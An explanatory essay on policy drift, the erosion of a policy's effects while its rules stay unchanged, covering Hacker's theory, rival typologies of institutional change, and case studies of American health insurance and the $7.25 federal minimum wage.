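# Policy drift: how protections erode without being cut

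## What policy drift is and how it is recognised

Policy drift occurs when changing circumstances alter a policy's effects while its formal rules stay the same. Political scientists mostly use the term for social programmes that have gradually come to protect people less, although no legislature voted to cut them. Electoral maps and labour laws can also drift, and drift can increase a policy's effects as well as reduce them.

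The plainest case is a sum of money in a statute. Suppose a law grants 1,000 dollars a month and contains no rule for adjusting the sum later. Its nominal value, the amount in money, stays at 1,000 dollars until the legislature changes it. Its real value, what that money buys, depends on prices:

real value = nominal amount × (starting prices ÷ current prices)

If prices rise by 3% a year, after 20 years they are about 1.81 times their starting level (1.03 to the power 20), and the 1,000 dollars buy what 554 dollars bought at the start. The benefit keeps about 74% of its value after ten years and loses half in a little over 23 years. A legislature would have to cut the benefit by 45% to produce the 20-year loss at once, and would have to raise it to about 1,806 dollars by the end of the period to prevent that loss. Changing a policy's rules or amounts so that it keeps its earlier effect is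 called updating. Indexation is a rule that updates an amount automatically with prices or earnings, without further votes.

### The definition

The American political scientist Jacob Hacker gave the term its present sense. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) defined drift as a change in the operation or effect of policies without significant change in their structure. In social policy, he found that drift came mainly from changes in the social context, especially new or greater risks that existing programmes were poorly equipped to handle. Because policymakers have little control over these changes, the resulting loss of protection looks natural or accidental.

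*The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) gives a later, stricter definition, under which a policy drifts when nobody updates it for new external circumstances and its outcomes shift as a result, while its rules and their interpretation stay the same. The requirement that interpretation stay the same separates drift from conversion, in which people turn an existing policy to new ends by reinterpreting it or administering it differently. Galvin and Hacker concede that the two often overlap in practice.

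Changes other than inflation can also cause drift. An inspectorate with a constant staff checks a smaller share of workplaces as their number grows. American social insurance took shape when most risks to a family's income came from a male breadwinner's job. Hacker describes how women's move into paid work, more frequent divorce and less stable earnings then exposed families to risks that the old programmes did not cover. Such a programme can pay every benefit it promised and still leave people less secure than their parents were. Drift can also expand a programme. Galvin and Hacker class American disability insurance as expansionary drift because its scope grew even though lawmakers had not revised its structure to expand it.

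Drift may be inadvertent. Lawmakers may fail to foresee a change, see it but spend their time on other bills, or want to update a policy but lack the votes. Drift can also be deliberate. People who dislike a programme, or who profit from its decline, need not repeal anything if they can block every proposal to adjust it. Hacker thought that much of the drift in American social policy was deliberate, and this kind interests political scientists most because it lets people win without legislating. *Policy drift and its reversal*, an article on American prescription drug coverage, makes blocking part of the definition, so there is no drift unless actors stop the adjustment. Galvin and Hacker reject that restriction, and the wider definition seems more useful because recipients lose the same purchasing power whether a lobby killed the increase or parliament forgot about it. Under that definition,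 researchers have to establish separately whether anyone blocked the update, using evidence about bills, votes and campaigns.

### The finding that welfare states had survived

Hacker was arguing against the view of most welfare state scholars at the time. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Paul Pierson had examined how far British and American conservatives succeeded in reducing social protection, which he called retrenchment. He counted any policy change that cut social spending, pushed the welfare state towards a minimal role for the poorest, or altered the political environment in ways that made these outcomes more likely later. By that measure, he found the basic structure of social policy comparatively stable.

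His explanation, as Hacker reports it, is that cutting a programme is much harder politically than expanding it. Expansion gives a particular group a noticeable benefit and spreads the cost thinly over everyone else. If a legislature later cuts pensions, for example, each pensioner loses a sum they will notice, while each taxpayer gains very little. By then the pensioners have also organised themselves and planned their retirement around the payments.

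Hacker did not dispute this reasoning, but he objected that Pierson had looked for change only in formal decisions. Critics had made the same complaint about the pluralists, political scientists of the 1950s who assessed power by who prevailed in observable decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power has a "second face": people also exercise it when they keep an issue off the agenda so that no decision is made. Hacker applied this idea to social policy. When opponents defeat a bill to extend health insurance while private coverage is shrinking, the number of unprotected people keeps rising, but a scholar who counts enacted reforms will record no change for that year.

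Much of Pierson's thesis survives the criticism. Hacker wrote that he was not refuting the research on the rarity of large programme reforms, and he agreed that the big American programmes had mostly remained intact. Pierson later conceded that he had underestimated British retrenchment in the 1980s. They differ largely over whether to measure the rules of a programme or the protection people get from it. Béland and Powell, writing on continuity and change in social policy, treat this "dependent variable problem" as something the whole field has to settle before it can explain anything. The two accounts also support each other to some extent. If open cuts are as politically risky as Pierson held, opponents of a popular programme have a strong reason to leave its rules alone and wait.

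### Four courses open to an opponent

Waiting is only one option for people who dislike a policy, and Hacker tried to work out when they would choose it. In his simplified model, they consider how easily they can reach their aims within the policy and how hard it would be to replace. A policy is easier to bend when its rules are vague, the people who carry it out have wide discretion, and its supporters are weak. The difficulty of replacing it depends mostly on the political system, in particular the number of veto points (stages at which someone can stop a proposal) and how far apart the parties stand. Combining the two factors gives four outcomes, and Hacker illustrates each with an American example.

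| | Policy is hard to convert (little discretion, strong supporters) | Policy is easy to convert (much discretion, weak supporters) |
|---|---|---|
| Political system makes formal change hard | Drift: existing programmes and private benefits cover less of what threatens people | Conversion: employers restructure the workplace benefits that the state subsidises |
| Political system makes formal change easier | Layering: Congress creates tax subsidies for private retirement accounts | Revision: Congress replaces the old system of cash welfare in 1996 |

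Layering means adding a new policy beside an old one so that the old one's role changes. The tax-favoured accounts in the table left Social Security, the American public pension, unchanged, but their conservative advocates hoped a parallel private system would eventually make the public one easier to challenge.

Hacker reaches the drift cell by ruling out conversion and repeal. A public pension with a detailed formula for every career cannot be converted, because officials have nothing to reinterpret. Numerous veto points and organised pensioners rule out repeal. But those veto points also make it harder for supporters to adjust the formula when it needs adjusting. An opponent who could never win a majority for a cut may need to hold only one committee or the presidency to prevent an increase. The United States of the 1980s and 1990s suited this strategy well because it had two legislative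 chambers, a separately elected president and frequent divided control.

Drift also has a place in a broader inventory of slow change. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in *Beyond Continuity*, a volume on the political economies of rich countries, offered a typology of the ways in which institutions transform themselves without a break. It has five modes:

- Displacement: arrangements that had a subordinate place gradually become the dominant ones. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a blog summary of the typology, cites the liberalisation of certain markets in the 1980s, where liberal practices already existed on a smaller scale.
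- Layering: reformers attach new elements to an institution and so alter how it works. If a school system keeps its neighbourhood schools and adds a voucher option, the vouchers may in time undermine the local financing on which those schools depend.
- Drift: the rules stay and the surroundings move. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party long neglected to shift parliamentary seats towards the growing cities, so that unchanged district boundaries gave rural votes more and more weight.
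- Conversion: people put old rules to new uses. The one-line clause of the American Constitution on commerce among the states became a foundation for labour rights in the 1930s and for civil rights in the 1960s.
- Exhaustion: an institution wears itself out by its normal working. A constructed example is an early-retirement scheme that a levy on wages pays for. Each retirement raises the levy on the remaining workers, dearer labour leads firms to retire more people early, and eventually too few contributors remain.

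The examples of the vouchers, the Japanese districts and the commerce clause come from *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen's opening chapter in a 2010 volume. Mahoney and Thelen kept four of the modes and left out exhaustion. Exhaustion ends with the institution breaking down, whereas a drifting policy can stay in force indefinitely.

### Two tables that disagree

Mahoney and Thelen also wanted to predict which mode would occur, so they adapted a table that Hacker had published in 2005. They broadly kept his two dimensions: how strongly the defenders of existing arrangements can veto change, and how much discretion the rules leave in interpretation and enforcement. But no cell in their table has the same entry as the corresponding cell in Hacker's 2004 table.

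| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong vetoes | Hacker: drift. Mahoney and Thelen: layering | Hacker: conversion. Mahoney and Thelen: drift |
| Weak vetoes | Hacker: layering. Mahoney and Thelen: displacement | Hacker: revision. Mahoney and Thelen: conversion |

Hacker, Mahoney and Thelen all expect drift where vetoes are strong, but Hacker contradicts the other two on discretion. The contradiction is in their prose, so it is not just an error in a table. Hacker writes that drift is most likely when a policy is hard to convert, while Mahoney and Thelen write that it is less likely when there is little room for discretion in enforcement.

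Hacker classifies conversion differently from Mahoney and Thelen, partly because they mean different things by a veto. In Hacker's table, political barriers hinder new legislation, and conversion is attractive because it avoids them. For example, an employer can redesign a pension plan within the tax rules without any new legislation. Mahoney and Thelen assume that strong veto players can also stop changes in how officials apply a rule, so in their table conversion needs weak vetoes. That leaves the cell with strong vetoes and much discretion for another kind of change.

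They use a wider notion of drift than Hacker does. Their formal definition is close to his, covering rules whose impact changes because the environment has shifted, but their account of the causes also includes neglect, which opens a gap between rules and enforcement. They point to American workplace safety law, which had very different results under different presidents depending on how vigorously the responsible agency enforced it. They also discuss Kenya, where swindlers sold forged land documents and politicians let them carry on, so that a system of property rights decayed even though its rules stayed in place. Neglect of this kind does require discretion, because somebody has to be free not to enforce the rules.

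The Japanese districts fit this account badly. Officials could apply the map exactly at every election and the distortion would still grow. Likewise, a benefit fixed at 1,000 dollars a month loses value as prices rise, even if it is always paid in full. Hacker's condition is the better guide for amounts and boundaries that a law fixes exactly, because their precision makes them vulnerable. Administrators cannot raise a fixed payment on their own when prices rise. Slack enforcement is a mixed case. If an agency's workload has outgrown its staff, the change comes from outside and counts as drift. If a new government tells inspectors to overlook violations, the practice of the policy has changed, which is closer to conversion. Galvin and Hacker describe neglected upkeep inside an agency as a "drift-like type of conversion", and a more precise classification may not be possible. The distinction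 matters most for labour law, where an old statute, a changed economy and shifting enforcement all have effects at once.

### Tests for recognising drift

This confusion was one reason for a second wave of work on method. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complained that the literature had no clear empirical indicators for telling drift, conversion and layering apart, and proposed some. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, wrote that the concept of drift "sets a high bar for empirical scholarship", because drift consists of inaction and is hard to see. Galvin and Hacker drew on these two articles and Hacker's own work to compile a list of characteristics that a researcher can look for.

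The easiest test is whether the policy updates itself. A reader can see from the statute whether an amount is indexed, and to what. A related test is whether the policy's effects depend on its context. Inflation reduces the real value of a fixed cash sum, whereas a ban on employing children under twelve has the same content whatever happens to prices. If a policy's effects don't depend on context, leaving its rules unchanged leaves the policy unchanged.

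It is harder to show that a realistic alternative existed and that lawmakers deliberately did not adopt it. Because a more generous programme can always be imagined, this requires evidence such as a bill that came close to passing, an earlier habit of regular increases, or a neighbouring jurisdiction that made the adjustment. Another test on the list is whether opponents could block a revision or impede its implementation. Both tests fit blocked drift much better than inadvertent drift, which Galvin and Hacker also accept as drift. They account for this by separating the concept's core properties from characteristics that are mainly methodological. A case in which nobody proposed an update can therefore still be drift, although it is harder to prove and does not imply intent.

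Finally, the change must be measurable over a reasonable period. If a legislature raises a benefit every two years in line with prices, and inflation is 3%, the benefit's real value falls to 94% just before each increase and then returns to 100%. An observer who compares the month after one increase with the month before the next will mistake a delay for erosion. Twenty years without an increase is more than a delay. For periods between these two, a researcher has to look at the full series and at how far apart increases normally were in the past.

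### Eroded relative to what?

The most serious objection to the concept is that whether a policy has lost effect can depend on the baseline chosen. Suppose a legislature indexes a pension to prices, and earnings rise 1.5% a year faster than prices. After 20 years the pension buys exactly what it bought at the start, but relative to earnings it has fallen to 74% of its starting level. People who think a pension exists to prevent hardship will conclude that the policy has kept its effect, while those who think it exists to preserve a retired worker's standing will conclude that it has lost a quarter of it.

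Hacker granted that one should not assume that welfare states ought to adjust whenever risks change, or that every gap between risks and benefits is deliberate. But he argued that a welfare state has aims as well as means, so an observer can fairly judge its development against the aims that lawmakers built into it. This works less well when a law does not state its purpose. Mahoney and Thelen note that many institutions result from ambiguous compromises between people who agreed on a means but wanted different things from it. Some of those who voted for a fixed sum, for example, may have left out indexation because they expected inflation to shrink the programme, which was the outcome they wanted.

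A more modest approach compares a policy's measured effect now with its effect at an earlier date, and claims only that the policy now does less. This avoids having to establish the policy's original intent. But the choice of date can be manipulated, since almost any benefit looks eroded next to its best year. It is sensible to name the baseline, report results for more than one where they differ, and put the most trust in findings of erosion that hold against both prices and earnings. These comparisons do not show whether the erosion was bad, since a programme may have outlived its purpose and the people who let it drift may have been right.

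Béland and Powell report another criticism, that drift, layering and conversion often describe episodes of change without explaining them. *Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies* calls drift an "intuitively appealing label" for a pattern that scholars seem to observe in many fields. The criticism is correct as far as the definition goes, since saying that the real value of a benefit fell because of drift adds little to saying that prices rose and nobody raised the benefit.

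Explaining drift requires claims about when it occurs. Galvin and Hacker expect more of it where parties are further apart, where veto points are more numerous and more binding, and where provisions for automatic updating are weaker. Capoccia, in a study of how institutions counteract gradual change from below, adds that it matters who controls the timing of reform, since incumbents with that power can delay or prevent it. These are causal claims that evidence could disprove, but they remain fairly loose, and the disagreement over discretion shows that the theory was not settled even among its founders.

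### The hypothesis about resistance

Pierson's account of why cuts fail and Hacker's account of why drift succeeds both assume that people will fight an open cut but let a slow erosion pass. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, may explain why. Whether people experience a change as a loss depends on their reference point, the level against which they judge it. If a legislature cuts a monthly benefit from 1,000 to 971 dollars while prices stand still, a recipient who compares the payment with last month's sees a loss of 29 dollars. If the payment stays at 1,000 dollars and prices rise by 3%, it buys only what 971 dollars bought before, but the same comparison shows no loss. A recipient has to compare purchasing power to see that the two losses are equal.

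The hypothesis is that a loss caused by drift meets less resistance than an open cut of equal real value. Reference points are one reason to expect this. Another is that a cut has a date and a list of those who voted for it, while Galvin and Hacker observe that blocking is generally less visible than open revision and harder to trace to particular groups. To rouse voters against drift, campaigners must persuade them that they would be better off if something had happened that did not. Galvin and Hacker therefore expect politicians and organised groups to lead most efforts against drift, so a fair test has to look at their conduct as well as at public opinion.

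A rival explanation predicts much the same outcomes. People may notice the erosion and object to it in large numbers but still fail to stop it, because updating the benefit requires a new law and their opponents hold a veto point. A benefit that has lost 45% of its value over 20 years is consistent with either explanation. Researchers can distinguish them by checking whether proposals to restore the value had majority support and were blocked, or whether hardly anyone asked for them. Comparing countries also helps. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons faces far fewer veto points than an American president does, so obstruction is a much less likely cause when a British benefit has eroded for years.

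## American health insurance since 1974

Hacker based his account of drift largely on American health insurance. From the mid-1970s to the early 2000s, Congress changed the rules for private health plans relatively little, while the plans protected fewer and fewer people. Many politicians and campaigners noticed this decline and some tried hard to stop it, so the case is better evidence of drift caused by obstruction than of drift caused by inattention.

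By the mid-1970s more than 80% of Americans had private health insurance, usually through an employer. The federal government supported this arrangement by not taxing health benefits as pay, which cost it more than $188 billion in 2004. Two public programmes dating from 1965 covered many of the rest. Medicare insured the elderly and, later, disabled people who could not work. Medicaid, run jointly by the federal government and the states, insured poor people in certain categories.

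### A clause in a pensions law

In 1974 Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), mainly to protect workplace pensions. Until then the states had sole authority over private health insurance, and hardly anyone noticed that the act also freed some health plans from state regulation. ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, except insurance laws, so a state can still tell an insurance company what its policies must cover. But the act forbids states to treat an employer's own plan as an insurance company. State rules therefore apply indirectly, through the insurer, when an employer buys a policy for its workers, but they do not apply when the employer pays the workers' medical bills itself, which is called self-funding or self-insurance.

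Firms with healthy workers had a second reason to fund their own plans. Insurers had traditionally pooled the medical costs of many workplaces and charged them all similar rates, so these firms subsidised firms with sick workers. Suppose an insurer charges the same premium to two firms, one with 900 workers whose care costs an average of 2,000 dollars a year and one with 100 older workers whose care costs an average of 6,000 dollars. The total is 2.4 million dollars, so the premium is 2,400 dollars per worker, leaving aside the insurer's expenses. If the larger firm leaves and pays its workers' medical bills itself, it saves 400 dollars per worker, or 360,000 dollars a year, and the smaller firm's premium rises to 6,000 dollars per worker.

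The smaller firm can't self-fund, because with so few workers a single serious illness could ruin its budget. Hacker adds that self-funding encouraged insurers to weed out customers with high expected costs. The chronically ill and people just below the age for Medicare found it increasingly hard to get insurance.

The 1974 clause exempting self-funded health plans from state regulation was an enacted change. Drift came afterwards, as large firms moved to these plans and Congress left the exemption alone. By then, states had become the main places where reformers could try to extend coverage, but they could not regulate self-funded plans. Employers who favored the exemption only had to keep Congress from revising it, and the subject's complexity helped them. The ERISA Industry Committee, a lobby that large employers founded in 1976, campaigned to preserve the exemption. Some unions helped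 because they managed self-funded plans jointly with employers.

The law never required most employers to offer health insurance, so a firm could drop it, stop covering workers' families or charge workers more. Hacker describes the overall decline of workplace insurance as a mixture of drift and conversion, the use of an existing policy for new ends. The weakening of state regulation is a clearer example of drift, because an unchanged exemption came to cover far more of the market.

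### The defeat of the Clinton plan

President Bill Clinton's health plan of 1993 would have guaranteed coverage to all Americans and required employers to contribute. According to the White House report that presented the plan, coverage had broadened steadily from the 1940s through the 1970s, but the number of uninsured people had been rising since the 1980s. This was almost exactly what Hacker later called drift. Conservatives, employers, insurers and private medical interests fought the plan. William Kristol, a conservative strategist who opposed it, warned that it would restore the Democrats' reputation as protectors of the middle class.

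The plan failed in 1994. In studies that count only enacted changes, that failure is what Hacker calls a "nonevent." It also meets one of the stricter tests for drift, because opponents deliberately blocked a realistic alternative.

It is less clear that they stopped something most people wanted. Hacker reports public enthusiasm for action, but he also attributes the defeat to Americans' fear that reform would endanger the private insurance they had. People who still had good coverage judged the plan by what they might lose, and the gradual decline of that coverage did not seem to change how they judged it. The same fear of loss had protected public programmes against conservative cuts, but here it helped preserve a private insurance system that was already protecting fewer people.

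### Who lost coverage

Between 1979 and 1998, the share of workers with insurance from their own employer fell from 66% to 54%. Among the lowest-paid fifth, it fell from almost 42% to just over 26%, according to Hacker's article. His later essay for the Social Science Research Council gives a starting figure of 46%, so the size of this group's loss is uncertain by a few percentage points, but low-paid workers clearly lost the most in proportion.

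Public programmes made up part of the difference. Congress extended Medicaid in the 1980s and created a separate programme for children in 1997. Even so, by the early 2000s about 43 million people had no insurance for a whole year, and about 75 million went without it at some point in a two-year period. Nearly nine in ten of the uninsured lived in a family headed by at least one worker.

The ERISA exemption was only one cause of all this. Hacker thinks it happened mainly because medical costs rose much faster than median wages, so employers and workers could no longer afford the premiums. Weaker unions and changing kinds of employment also contributed. The exemption helped break up the pools and limited what states could do in response, but nobody in this literature has estimated how many people would have kept their insurance without it.

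People with insurance were also at risk. According to the SSRC essay, more than 14 million Americans under 65 spent over a quarter of their earnings on premiums and medical bills in 2004, and 10 million of them were insured. Medicare's protection also eroded through drift. By the early 1990s, its beneficiaries were spending a larger share of their income on medical care than the elderly had when the programme began, because costs had risen faster than its payments.

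Other risks fell outside public protection altogether. A 1993 law entitled some workers to family leave but exempted small employers and provided no income. The United States had no universal insurance for long-term care. About half of people filing for personal bankruptcy around 2000 cited illness, childbirth, a death in the family or large medical bills, compared with 11% in 1964, though different researchers collected the two figures.

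### Risk privatization

Hacker calls the general process risk privatization. It means breaking up or weakening the insurance pools that protect poorer and higher-risk people at reduced cost, leaving individuals and families to cope largely on their own. This can happen without a government selling or abolishing anything. Governments may openly change who is eligible, administrators may apply the rules differently, or people may face new or greater risks that the existing pools do not cover.

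Spending totals are a poor guide to this process. In the example of the two firms, medical spending is 2.4 million dollars both before and after the pool breaks up, but the workers with the highest costs lose their subsidy. Rising prices make the totals even more misleading. If the cost of insuring a worker doubles while the share of workers with employer coverage falls from 66% to 54%, total spending on that coverage rises by about 64% in a workforce of constant size.

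The same problem arises with pensions. An employer can replace a guaranteed pension with an investment account and contribute as much as before, but the worker now bears the risk of a falling stock market. Hacker also objects to relying on figures for redistribution, which measure how much money moves from richer to poorer households in a given year but show very little about what happens to a household when someone loses a job or falls ill.

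However, the concept can blur the difference between increases in risk that are hard to trace to anyone's decisions, such as more frequent divorce, and policymakers' decisions to pass risk on to individuals, such as new tax breaks for individual accounts. Farrell drew this distinction in *Jacob Hacker* (2006), a sympathetic review of Hacker's book on the subject. Evidence that families face more risk therefore does not show that anyone shifted it to them.

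### The dispute over income volatility

Hacker's most striking evidence was an index of how much family incomes fluctuate, which he and Nigar Nargis based on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed thousands of American families since the late 1960s. They reported that the variance of family income over time more than doubled between 1974 and 1998. By their measure, income instability reached a peak in the mid-1990s at roughly five times its level in the early 1970s.

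Hacker and Elisabeth Jacobs later gave reasons to doubt that peak. In *The Rising Instability of American Family Incomes, 1969-2004* (Economic Policy Institute, 2008), they acknowledged that the survey's procedures had changed in the 1990s and that some very low incomes recorded then were probably errors. They removed incomes of one dollar or less, trimmed the top and bottom 1% of the rest, and used pre-tax income because they had found inconsistencies in the after-tax data. They then compared each working-age adult's family income, adjusted for family size, with its average over a four-year period. The variance of these short-term deviations rose by 99% between 1973 and 2004.

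Other researchers reached different figures, partly because they measured different things:

| Estimate | Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | Variance of family income over time | 1974–1998 | More than doubled |
| Hacker and Jacobs | Variance of short-term deviations in family income | 1973–2004 | Up 99% |
| Gosselin and Zimmerman | A variant of the same method | 1970–1998 | Up 118% |
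| Dynan, Elmendorf and Sichel | Standard deviation of percentage changes in family income | 1970s–2000s | Up 36% |
| Congressional Budget Office, preliminary | Family income, from a survey matched with wage records | 1984/85–2001/02 | No consistent rise |

The 99% and 36% figures are closer than they look. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so a 99% rise in variance means a rise of about 41% in the standard deviation. Hacker and Jacobs also measured the share of working-age people whose family income fell by at least half within two years. It rose from just over 4% in the early 1970s to more than 8% in the early 2000s, peaking at nearly 10% in 2002.

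The Congressional Budget Office's results are harder to reconcile with these findings. *How has income volatility evolved?* (2007), a blog post responding to questions about Hacker's claims, quoted the office's conclusion that the variability of individual earnings had changed little since 1980. That conclusion is compatible with Hacker's results, because a family's income also includes a partner's earnings and government benefits, and changes when a couple separates. But the office then also examined family incomes, and its preliminary results showed no consistent increase in variability after the mid-1980s.

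Hacker replied in The New Republic's *Say It Ain’t So, Cbo* that the period began just after two deep recessions, when volatility was already high. He also objected that the office had matched survey answers with Social Security wage records and dropped everyone it could not match, which by 2002 was more than 40% of the sample. If those people had the least stable incomes, dropping them would hide an increase in volatility. His suspicion is reasonable, but he had not seen the full analysis and could not show that he was right.

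The increase in income instability from the early 1970s to the early 1980s is the better-established part of Hacker's claim, and by his own revised estimate much of the total rise came before 1985. The later trend is more doubtful, and the fivefold peak is unreliable. Unstable incomes are evidence of risk, but they do not by themselves show that a policy has lost its effect. Hacker's comparison of income losses before and after taxes and benefits is more relevant to that question. In the SSRC essay he reported that taxes and benefits reduced the median fall in family income by about a third in the early 1970s, but hardly at all by the early 2000s. He conceded that the comparison left out benefits in kind, such as health care, which had grown. Later problems with the after-tax data are another reason for caution about the size of the change.

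### From erosion to the Affordable Care Act

Reformers who could not change the national system tried to work around it. Extensions of Medicaid and the children's programme left workplace insurance as it was. Massachusetts went further in 2006, when a Democratic legislature and a Republican governor agreed on a law that brought the state close to universal coverage. It required individuals to obtain insurance, an idea that conservative policy experts had suggested first. Galvin and Hacker point out that the state probably could not have required more of employers, because under the 1974 clause federal law would have overridden any such state requirement.

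Meanwhile the drift had begun to hurt some of the groups that had profited from it. Most small employers had stopped providing insurance and most large ones had become self-funded, so insurers were losing their traditional business. But they could earn money from Medicare and Medicaid, which conservatives had opened to private plans to limit the government's role. Hospitals and doctors had more unpaid bills. Drug manufacturers worried that patients could no longer afford their products. These industries also feared that if they refused to compromise, Congress might eventually extend public insurance to everyone.

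Reform groups also moved closer together. Industrial unions had long defended the workplace benefits they negotiated, while unions of service workers saw little value in a system that assumed stable jobs. Between 2000 and 2007, the share of workers with employer insurance fell by almost 10 percentage points, which made defending workplace benefits less attractive.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 followed from this alignment, but it also required Democratic control of both Congress and the presidency. The act expanded Medicaid, required most people to have insurance, and subsidised private policies for people without workplace coverage. Senators removed a proposed public insurer that would have competed with private ones. Galvin and Hacker argue that drift explains the form of the act better than the election result does, because lawmakers built around workplace insurance instead of replacing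 it. The act ended a long period of failed attempts to extend coverage, but it left in place much of the arrangement that had drifted, including the ERISA exemption from state regulation.

### The subsidies that expired in 2025

The Affordable Care Act's subsidies later shrank in a very different way, when a temporary increase expired. In 2021 Congress made the subsidies more generous and extended them to people with higher incomes, and in 2022 it prolonged these changes until the end of 2025. Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency as that date approached, and opponents of the increase could let it lapse without passing a repeal or even holding a vote.

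Senate Democrats refused to support a government funding bill unless it extended the enhanced subsidies. The resulting shutdown lasted 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, longer than any before it, and ended without an extension. In December, a three-year extension won 51 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, and the subsidies lapsed on schedule.

KFF, an American health policy research organisation, projected that the average subsidised customer's annual premium payment would rise from 888 dollars in 2025 to 1,904 dollars in 2026, a 114% increase. About 23 million people signed up for 2026, compared with about 24 million the year before. Sign-ups overstate lasting coverage because some people drop out when they have to pay. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 230 to 196 to extend the enhanced subsidies for three years, with 17 Republicans in favour, but the bill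 still needed 60 votes in the Senate.

The additional payments ended on a date fixed by law, and would have ended even if prices, wages and medical costs had not changed. Their loss was therefore not drift, although opponents won by doing nothing. A scheduled expiry resembles an open cut that an earlier legislature has already written into law. But here, unlike in an ordinary cut, the benefit's supporters chose the date themselves, so opponents could claim that they were merely letting a temporary measure end.

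The issue drew public attention despite that excuse. People could compare one year's bill with the next, and campaigners knew months ahead when the increase would come. Spread over 20 years, the same loss would have added about 51 dollars a year to the average payment and given campaigners no particular date to organise around. The episode suggests that gradualness reduces resistance to a loss more than inaction does, but one case cannot settle the matter, especially when the parties had been fighting over the underlying law for 15 years. Inaction still gave opponents of the subsidies a large advantage in Congress. Supporters had public attention and a majority of the votes cast in the Senate but could not prevent the expiry.

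## The federal minimum wage since 2009

Since 24 July 2009, federal law has required most American employers to pay at least $7.25 an hour. The effect of drift is easier to isolate here than in health insurance, which declined for many reasons at once. The law sets the minimum wage in dollars, and prices have risen. Congress has also voted on several increases, so it is easier to see who stopped them.

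The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 created the minimum wage without indexing it. The rate changes only when Congress passes a new one, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Possible Indexation of the Federal Minimum Wage*. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, in *The Minimum Wage*, counts 22 increases since 1938, or about one every three years up to 2009. A 2007 law scheduled the last three, and Congress has passed none in the 17 years since, the longest gap in the history of the minimum wage.

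### What $7.25 buys

The consumer price index stood at 215.351 in July 2009, according to the table in US Inflation Calculator's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U) from 1913 to 2026*. By October 2026 it had reached 337.511, the figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The real value of the minimum wage in July 2009 dollars is therefore:

7.25 × (215.351 ÷ 337.511) = 4.63

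The federal minimum wage of $7.25 has lost 36% of its purchasing power since 2009, and Congress would have to raise it to $11.36 to make up the loss. The table below repeats this calculation for each July and gives the share of hourly workers who earned $7.25 or less. The share comes from Bureau of Labor Statistics data that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes in FRED's *Employed* series.

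| Year | Real value of $7.25, in July 2009 dollars | Hourly workers at or below the federal minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7.25 | 4.9% |
| 2010 | 7.16 | 6.0% |
| 2011 | 6.91 | 5.2% |
| 2012 | 6.81 | 4.7% |
| 2013 | 6.68 | 4.3% |
| 2014 | 6.55 | 3.9% |
| 2015 | 6.54 | 3.3% |
| 2016 | 6.49 | 2.7% |
| 2017 | 6.38 | 2.3% |
| 2018 | 6.20 | 2.1% |
| 2019 | 6.09 | 1.9% |
| 2020 | 6.03 | 1.5% |
| 2021 | 5.72 | 1.4% |
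| 2022 | 5.27 | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 5.11 | 1.1% |
| 2024 | 4.96 | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 4.83 | 1.0% |
| 2026 (October) | 4.63 | – |

The federal minimum wage lost 17% of its value in the first eleven years, when inflation was low, and another 23% in the six years after July 2020. A full-time job at $7.25 pays about $15,080 a year, and in 2025 that fell below the official poverty threshold for a single person, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The minimum wage is now the lowest it’s been in 70 years*.

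Very few workers in the United States now earn exactly the federal minimum wage. The share of workers at or below it fell from 6.0% in 2010, the first full year at $7.25, to 1.0% in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 844,000 such workers in 2025, of whom only 79,000 reported earning exactly $7.25 and the rest reported less. Most workers at or below the minimum are in restaurants and similar jobs, and the bureau leaves tips out of their hourly pay.

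The minimum wage's real value peaked in 1968, when the rate was $1.60. That equals $15.79 in October 2026 dollars by the ordinary price index, but the Economic Policy Institute's *Setting high standards for a federal minimum wage* gives $12.62. The institute uses indexes that show less past inflation, as Zipperer explains in *Real value of the minimum wage (adjusted for inflation)*. The current rate is 43% or 54% below the peak, depending on the index, and it has lost between 30% and 36% of its real value since 2009.

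The minimum wage has declined similarly relative to other workers' pay. It was about 61% of the median wage in 1968, according to the Economic Policy Institute. It was 45% in 2009, when the median was $15.95, and 30% in 2025, when the median was $24.51. These medians may not come from fully comparable surveys, but the percentage has clearly fallen. The minimum wage has eroded whether it is compared with prices or with earnings.

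### The tipped minimum

Employers may pay tipped workers a lower cash wage, which has been $2.13 an hour since 1991. If tips do not bring a worker's pay up to $7.25, the employer must pay the difference, although the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities notes that this duty is hard to enforce. By October 2026, $2.13 bought what 85 cents had bought in April 1991, a loss of 60%.

The tipped minimum wage has lost value to inflation and has also fallen relative to the general minimum. In 1991 the general minimum was $4.25, and employers had to pay half of it while tips could cover the rest. Congress later raised the general minimum to $7.25 but left the tipped minimum at $2.13, so tips can now cover $5.12 of the general minimum, or 71%. Employers whose staff earned enough in tips did not have to contribute to those increases, because customers' tips covered them.

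### Why Congress has not raised it

Most Americans say they want a higher minimum wage. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 62% supported $15 an hour. *Raise the 7.25 Federal Minimum Wage* (2026), from the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), cites a 2024 poll in which 64% of likely voters supported $17. CEPR's *The Federal Minimum Wage Hits a Seven-Decade Low* cites another poll in which 86% of likely voters, including 84% of Republicans, said $7.25 was not enough for the average worker to afford basic necessities.

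The Senate's rules are one obstacle to an increase. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a raise. In April 2014, a bill to raise the minimum wage to $10.10 fell short of 60 votes, with 54 senators voting to take it up and 42 voting against. In July 2019, the House of Representatives passed an increase to $15 by 231 votes to 199, but the Senate's Republican leaders never put it to a vote.

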